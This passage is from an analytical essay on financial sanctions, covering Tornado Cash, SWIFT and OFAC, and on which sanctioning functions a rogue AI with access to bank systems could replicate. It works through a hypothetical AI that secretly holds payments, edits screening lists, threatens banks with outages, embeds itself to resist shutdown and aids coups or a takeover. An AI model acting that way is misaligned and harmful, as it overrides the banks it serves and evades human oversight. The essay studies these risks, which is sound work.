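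3. Later, the user gives the software a mathematical proof of knowing a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to.
4. The software pays 10 ether to a new address. Anyone can see the withdrawal, but not which deposit it came from.

The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically on the blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or delete the main ones. The issuer of a stablecoin can block a particular user, but after that no one, including the developers, could do so in those pools.

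OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List on 8 August 2022. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Critics replied that $7 billion was close to the total that had passed through the service, including lawful transfers. One user who later sued had wanted to donate to Ukraine anonymously.

The listing still had a large effect because many companies that the software and its users relied on were subject to American law. GitHub removed the project's code, and a stablecoin issuer froze tokens at the listed addresses. Companies that connect ordinary users to Ethereum blocked access to the software. Deposits fell sharply. But the smart contracts kept accepting money from anyone who could reach them another way, including hackers willing to ignore OFAC.

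Six users sued the Treasury with support from the crypto exchange Coinbase. A district judge in Texas ruled against them in 2023, but a federal appeals court in New Orleans reversed the decision on 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the court had to decide whether the unchangeable smart contracts were property at all:

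- **Ownership:** In ordinary language, property is something that a person can own, and owners can normally exclude others from using it. Nobody could exclude anyone from these smart contracts, not even their creators.
- **Contracts:** OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts. But a legal contract needs at least two parties, and the court found only a program with nobody on the other side.
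- **Services:** The regulations also include services. The court treated the software as a tool that someone might use to provide a service, rather than as a service itself.

The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could list, and its ruling did not protect smart contracts that someone can still change.

The government's best argument was that Congress wrote the law broadly, to cover "any property" and "any interest", so that presidents could respond to new threats. A federal judge in Florida had also accepted OFAC's position. The appeals court's argument about ownership seems stronger, since even broad words have limits. Still, the ruling means developers can put software beyond this power by giving up control of it. The judges acknowledged that the law might need updating but said that was Congress's job.

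OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, about 31 months after adding it. The following month, the district court declared the listing unlawful.

Governments could still prosecute the people who had built Tornado Cash, but convicting them did not stop the software. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

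### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who had access | Who had legal authority | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | Thieves | Bangladesh Bank, over its account | A few days | Bank staff's suspicions |
| US Treasury | DOGE staff, mostly to read data | The agencies that certified payments | Under two weeks at first | A resignation, then a court order |
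| SWIFT, 2012 | SWIFT | The EU | Almost four years | The nuclear agreement |
| SWIFT, 2018 | SWIFT | No EU order, but an American threat | Until at least 2025, when EU sanctions returned | No public reversal |
| ICBC Financial Services | Criminals, then firms that disconnected it | Nobody ordered the cutoff | Trading recovered in days, connections later | Manual work, the parent's money and repairs |
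| Tornado Cash | Nobody could change the main pools | OFAC, until it lost in court | About 31 months | The court ruling and delisting |

Governments backed the longest cutoffs. A government can keep up the pressure after the first day, and companies that obey it usually don't expect to have to reverse what they did. The victims of intruders, by contrast, wanted to restore normal business and had help from banks, courts or a parent company.

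Duration is a poor measure of damage, though. The thieves in the Bangladesh case needed only a few days to cause a loss that years of lawsuits have not repaired. Recovery was easiest where records were accurate and people cooperated. An intruder who changed a bank's records might make it much harder for employees to know whom to pay, however much time they had.

Five cases are too few to show how often access without authority succeeds, and these five are unusually well known. Public cases probably make intruders look less successful than they are, because a thief or spy who read payment data and never got caught would not appear in a court file.

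The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of legal authority. The thieves wanted to keep money, DOGE staff wanted to review spending, and the ransomware gang wanted a ransom. None of them tried to keep a company out of the dollar system for years. Someone with that goal wouldn't need to find a safe place for stolen money, which was one of the hardest parts of the Bangladesh robbery.

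None of the intruders controlled several major banks at once, so when one firm failed, its counterparties could disconnect it and keep working. Those cases can't show how well manual settlement or recall requests would work if the counterparties' systems were compromised too.

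## Which functions an AI with only operational access could replicate

Suppose an AI system wants to keep the Turkish palm oil importer out of the dollar system for years. The AI can read, hold, send and reroute payments at one or more American banks, and it can change those banks' screening lists and settings. It holds no office, has no standing in court, and gets no cooperation from officials.

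There is no public evidence that any AI has this much access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI system's access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, such as being allowed to start financial transactions. The harm that a loss of human control could do depends on both, and on the setting, such as a financial system or a power grid. But permission to start transactions comes from the bank that runs the software. It lets the AI move that bank's money but gives it no power over other banks.

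### Four tests

A designation has effects that a held payment may lack. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the action bind institutions the AI does not run? OFAC's listing of the importer reaches Bank A, Bank B and any American bank that opens next year.
2. Does it protect those who comply? If the importer sues Bank A for freezing its money, IEEPA gives the bank a defense.
3. Does it survive discovery? OFAC wants everyone to know that it listed the importer, because the listing works better when more banks hear of it.
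4. Can someone lift it on terms that others trust? The importer can petition OFAC, and banks can rely on OFAC's notice if it removes the name.

Even the US government has trouble meeting the fourth test. In 2007 it agreed that North Korea could recover its money from Banco Delta Asia, but commercial banks still refused to transfer it. When OFAC removes someone from its sanctions list, though, that at least settles the legal question, and a bank can cite the removal years later.

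| Function | Could the AI do it? | Binds others? | Protects those who comply? | Survives discovery? | Trusted lifting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an emergency | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gathering evidence | Largely, for payment data | No | No | The knowledge does, but the access may not | Nothing to lift |
| Listing a target | It could imitate this for a time | No | No | No | No |
| Stopping payments | It could imitate this for a time | No, except with a stablecoin | No | No | No |
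| Licensing | It could imitate this for single payments | No | No | A completed payment might | No |
| Section 311 finding | It could imitate the cutoff for a time | No | No | No, though a bank run might | No |
| Punishing violations | No, though it could do harm | No | No | Some losses might | No |

### Where access is enough

The AI could replicate evidence gathering best, because it can read payments without anyone having to obey it, trust it, or know it exists. If the bank discovers the AI and shuts it out, the AI may still have what it learned.

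Information from a hub can be valuable even to someone who can't close it. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain before the First World War. So much of the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through Britain that its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how a blockade might interrupt them.

The AI might do better than the Treasury in some ways, because the legal limits on the Treasury's searches of SWIFT data would not restrain it. But it would still miss whatever was outside its systems, such as the power of attorney that connects the importer to the Iranian businessman. OFAC can use evidence to designate someone, and prosecutors can use it to win a conviction, but the AI could act on what it found only through the systems it already controlled.

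### Lists, freezes and releases

If the AI added the importer to Bank A's internal list, it would imitate only the last step of a designation, when banks add the new name to their lists. Bank B would have no reason to copy the entry. The importer's landlord, shipping company and insurer would not hear of it, whereas an OFAC listing would affect all of them if they were American or wanted to keep their dollar accounts.

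The AI could also publish its own list, as private groups already do. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group, names companies that it accuses of doing business with Iran, and some have left the country after its campaigns. A published list can therefore have influence without legal force. But companies that respond to such campaigns are worried about their reputations or about American sanctions that might follow, and an anonymous AI that had broken into a bank would exert very little moral pressure.

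The AI could more closely replicate OFAC's ability to stop payments. While the AI holds the $5 million, the producer in Jakarta doesn't get paid, just as if OFAC had blocked the money. But the hold lasts only until an employee looks for an order authorizing it and finds none. A stablecoin freeze would affect people outside the AI's banks, though it too would end once the issuer regained control.

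Unlike a freeze, a release of money may be impossible to undo. A Fedwire transfer is final, so if the AI sends a blocked $5 million to Jakarta, Bank A can't simply take it back when it discovers the mistake. The AI's imitation of a license could therefore last longer than its imitation of a freeze. But the producer needs confidence that the payment is legal and that the next one will also go through, which the AI can't provide.

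The AI could close a foreign bank's accounts only at the American banks it runs, so indirect payments could still go through other banks. A Section 311 finding also comes with reasons that a foreign regulator can check and act on. The Emirates' central bank responded to FinCEN's proposal by reviewing Banque Misr's branches, but after an unexplained outage it would probably want to review the New York bank.

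### Orders and penalties

An emergency declaration works by changing what courts will enforce, not by moving money, so access to payment software would not help an AI replicate one. The AI could draft an order that was correct down to the section numbers, but bank lawyers would look for it in the Federal Register and not find it.

Punishment is almost as hard to replicate. The AI could take $10 million from a bank that had served the importer, and the bank would lose as much as if OFAC had fined it that amount. But unlike a fine, which usually closes a case, the theft would prompt an investigation. The AI also can't imprison anyone.

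The AI would also have trouble punishing banks. A penalty deters other banks only if they know what it was for, so the AI would have to tell them which customer to avoid and what would happen if they didn't. That would reveal that someone was interfering with their payments, and a secret freeze lasts longer if nobody understands it. OFAC doesn't face this conflict, because publicity helps it both enforce freezes and deter banks.

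### A bank with a fifth of dollar clearing

The effect of these tests depends on how large a bank the AI controls and how soon people notice. Suppose the importer now sends $10 million each business day, in many payments spread evenly over ten hours. The AI controls one New York bank that handles a fifth of dollar clearing, and it holds every payment from the importer that reaches the bank.

A payment usually involves two New York banks, one for the sender's bank and one for the recipient's. If each has a one-in-five chance of being the AI's bank, the payment misses the AI only when both are other banks:

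- **Payments that miss the AI's bank:** 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- **Payments that reach it:** 100% − 64% = 36%

Employees discover the interference after five hours. By then the AI has held $1.8 million (36 percent) of the $5 million the importer has sent. The bank releases the money and apologizes.

If OFAC designates the importer instead, every American bank has to stop all $10 million of the importer's daily payments for as long as the designation lasts. Over a year of 250 business days, that is $2.5 billion. Even if the importer uses front companies to get half of this through, the designation still prevents $1.25 billion of payments, about 700 times as much as the AI delayed.

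A fifth is not an extreme assumption. J.P. Morgan put its share of dollar payments sent over SWIFT at 28.7 percent in the last quarter of 2024, although this isn't quite the same thing as a share of clearing. The next table changes the assumptions, using this formula:

*money held = $10 million × share of payments that reach the AI × days until discovery or rerouting, whichever comes first*

| Assumption | Payments that reach the AI | Time | Money held |
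|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36% | 5 hours | $1.8 million |
| Banks reroute after 2 hours | 36% | 2 hours | $0.7 million |
| The AI's bank has a 28.7% share | 49% | 5 hours | $2.5 million |
| The AI runs banks with half the market | 75% | 5 hours | $3.8 million |
| Discovery takes 20 days, but banks reroute after one | 36% | 1 day | $3.6 million |
| Discovery takes 20 days and nobody reroutes | 36% | 20 days | $72 million |
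| The AI runs every clearing bank for 20 days | 100% | 20 days | $200 million |

A bigger market share helps the AI less than more time before discovery does. Going from a fifth of the market to half only doubles the money held. A 20-day delay in discovery matters much more, but only if the importer's partners keep sending payments to a bank that isn't delivering them, which they probably wouldn't. Market share becomes decisive when the AI runs every clearing bank (last row), because there is then nowhere to reroute payments, and for 20 days the importer is as badly off as under a designation.

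The calculation assumes an average importer. If the AI's bank were the only New York correspondent of the importer's bank in Istanbul, the AI would catch all the importer's payments. The Istanbul bank might need weeks to open another account in New York, but in the meantime it could send payments through a foreign bank that already had one.

A real outage gives some idea of how fast banks find another route. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied a cyberattack that lasted several days and hit a company that supplied core technology to many American banks. They don't disclose the company's name or the dates. The company took its systems offline, which cut the banks' usual connection to Fedwire. The banks switched to slower, more manual methods, without which they would have sent nothing. On the first day, which was the worst, they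 sent an estimated 46 percent less money than they would have without the attack, based on a comparison with banks that didn't use the company.

If the importer's banks did equally well, the AI would hold about $0.8 million in the original example instead of $1.8 million. This comparison is rough because the banks in the outage only had to change how they reached Fedwire, whereas the Istanbul bank would have to find a different correspondent. Large banks also coped better in the outage, according to the version that Kotidis and Schreft published in 2025.

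The Federal Reserve helped by keeping Fedwire open into the evening, which raised the value of the affected banks' payments by 6 percent on the first day. A company designated by OFAC would get no such help, because the authorities and banks that try to get customers' money moving when a bank's systems fail have a legal duty to stop a designated company's payments.

### Could fear replace the law?

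The most serious objection to these verdicts is that banks might obey the AI out of fear. Suppose the importer's business earns a bank $50,000 a year, and the AI threatens an outage that would cost the bank $20 million. The bank would expect to save money by dropping the importer if it put the chance of the AI carrying out the threat above 0.25 percent. Banks often refuse legal business for much the same reason when they fear OFAC.

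A bank can also normally close a customer's account legally after giving notice, whereas it needs protection from lawsuits when it freezes a customer's money. The AI could therefore fail the second test and still get a bank to close the importer's account.

Companies do give in to criminals who disable their systems. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers about $4.4 million in May 2021 to restore its computers. Institutions might also give in because they expect others to. Political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued this about military coups, telling WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable." Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains his argument that each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when officers believe that the others will support it.

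Sanctions also depend partly on what people expect of each other, as the collapse of ABLV showed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, uses a bank run as the standard example of a self-fulfilling belief. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If an AI convinced every bank that the others were about to drop the importer, they might all drop it without any law requiring them to.

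The AI would struggle to sustain such a belief. ABLV's correspondent banks expected a ban because FinCEN had the power to finalize the one it had proposed. A bank that received a demand from the AI could call the Treasury, which could publicly deny that the importer was under sanctions, and access to payment systems would not let the AI prevent that denial. Coup plotters try to prevent such denials by seizing broadcasters. In Turkey in 2016 they didn't manage to silence the President, who spoke to the country by video call on live television, and the coup failed.

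The government could also make it worse for a bank to obey the AI than to refuse. A regulator that can revoke a bank's license could forbid the bank to follow the AI's instructions, and the Federal Reserve could lend to a bank that lost payments because it refused. After Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom, the Justice Department seized most of the bitcoin within about a month, so the authorities can sometimes act even after a victim gives in.

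Threats would probably work best on banks the AI could reach, and over customers those banks hardly needed. A customer who earned the same bank $5 million a year would be worth keeping unless the threat had at least a 25 percent chance of coming true. A bank outside the AI's reach could take on any customer the others dropped. So an AI might force a small company out of several banks for days or weeks, perhaps longer if the banks decided the company wasn't worth the trouble. Keeping a major bank out of the dollar system would be much harder.

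An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody could stop it, would not need banks to respect its orders, and some people who write about AI risk worry about this possibility. But control of payments would not by itself provide such a lead, because a government that lost its payment systems would still have police, soldiers and courts. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, seems consistent with this. The new routes to power it describes all rely on military force, and its more conventional ones involve military officers or a head of state.

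### Could an AI get authority from officials?

An AI might also gain authority by influencing the people who have it. This goes beyond the assumption that no official cooperates, but it may be the more realistic danger. Suppose OFAC uses an AI system to write its evidence memorandums. The AI concludes that the importer is a front for the Iranian businessman, another AI checks the sources, and a busy official signs. The importer is now on the SDN List, and the action passes the tests because it is a real designation. Every American bank must comply, IEEPA protects the banks that do, and discovering the AI's role doesn't cancel the listing.

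*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future like this for governments in general. Politicians would still hold office and people would still vote, but both would increasingly depend on AI systems to advise on laws, write them and explain them. No AI would have to break in or threaten anyone. The paper argues that governments have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and comply voluntarily, so a government that needed them less might also listen to them less.

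The sanctions system also depends on people who can object, such as the lawyers who check OFAC's files. David Lebryk's departure from the Treasury in 2025 suggests that one person's objection may not be enough, but a leader who wants to abuse a power still has to find people willing to carry out the orders.

Forethought argues that AI could remove this check if it replaced officials with systems loyal to a single leader. It adds that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they don't have enough staff. OFAC fits this description well because it has a small staff and broad criteria. A President with an unlimited supply of AI investigators could list many more people, including ones chosen for political reasons. The AI would then have made the existing sanctions apparatus much more powerful for whoever controlled it, rather than replicating it.

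Jedlička thinks that scenarios of gradual decline underestimate resistance because they describe feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and organized opposition. People might react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens.

Banks' behavior in 2026 partly supports both sides. The large banks that locked out customers' AI agents resisted as Jedlička expects, but BNY has welcomed its own "digital employees". Banks seem to resist AI that works for someone else more than AI that saves them money, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second kind.

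A bank's dependence on its AI could also weaken the third test. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), predicts that savvy AI agents will embed themselves in essential functions such as financial systems, which would make them harder to switch off. If Bank A could not screen or route payments without its AI, it might keep running the AI for days after discovering the interference.

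The usual protection against this is redundancy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares AI with safety-critical engineering, which uses several layers of backup so that no single failure is catastrophic. It also cites the extra requirements regulators imposed on the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis to make trouble at one less likely to bring down the rest. Regulators could similarly require a large bank to show that it can process its most important payments without its main AI supplier. Unused backups are expensive, though, and competition would push banks to cut them.

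### Damage without control

Someone who doesn't care which companies suffer needs much less power than OFAC has. Farrell and Newman allow for this when they write that countries that don't control a hub may still play a disruptive role.

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated how far such a disruption could spread. They took Fedwire payments from 2018 and supposed that one of the five most active banks could receive money for a day but not send any. Money would pile up at that bank while others waited for it. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far below their usual level. On average, 6 percent of institutions were impaired, but these were mostly large and held 38 percent of bank assets. The published version (2022) puts the impaired share of the network at 31 percent.

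*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) estimates that the other banks' shortfall would grow from $160 billion after a one-day outage to about $1.5 trillion after a five-day outage.

These figures come from a model whose basic version assumes that nobody reacts. In practice, the Federal Reserve could lend banks the missing money, and regulators could suspend some of their rules or declare a bank holiday to allow time for repairs. Eisenbach and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no cyberattack had caused a systemic crisis in the American financial system. In the outage that Kotidis and Schreft studied, other banks ran short of money and had to borrow or use their reserves, but the attack disrupted only 0.32 percent of Fedwire payments on its worst day. The largest banks usually send payments to Fedwire directly, so an attack on one of them could be far more serious.

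An AI could do enormous harm without any legal authority, for example by causing an outage at a large bank. But sanctions are useful to a government because they can shut out one importer while the rest of the economy carries on. An outage can't do that, because it also stops payments by hospitals, pension funds and the importer's competitors. This difference may not be very reassuring to someone whose main concern is safety.

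Disruption might also help someone gain authority. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. The post argues that a small group would not need overwhelming force if it could cause targeted disruption at the right moment. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the crisis to claim emergency powers.

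An American President could do something similar with IEEPA, since a cyberattack that seemed to come from abroad would easily qualify as a foreign threat. The new powers would belong to the President, not the AI. Whether that distinction lasted would depend on how much the President relied on the AI to use those powers. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. The AI might then take power for itself.
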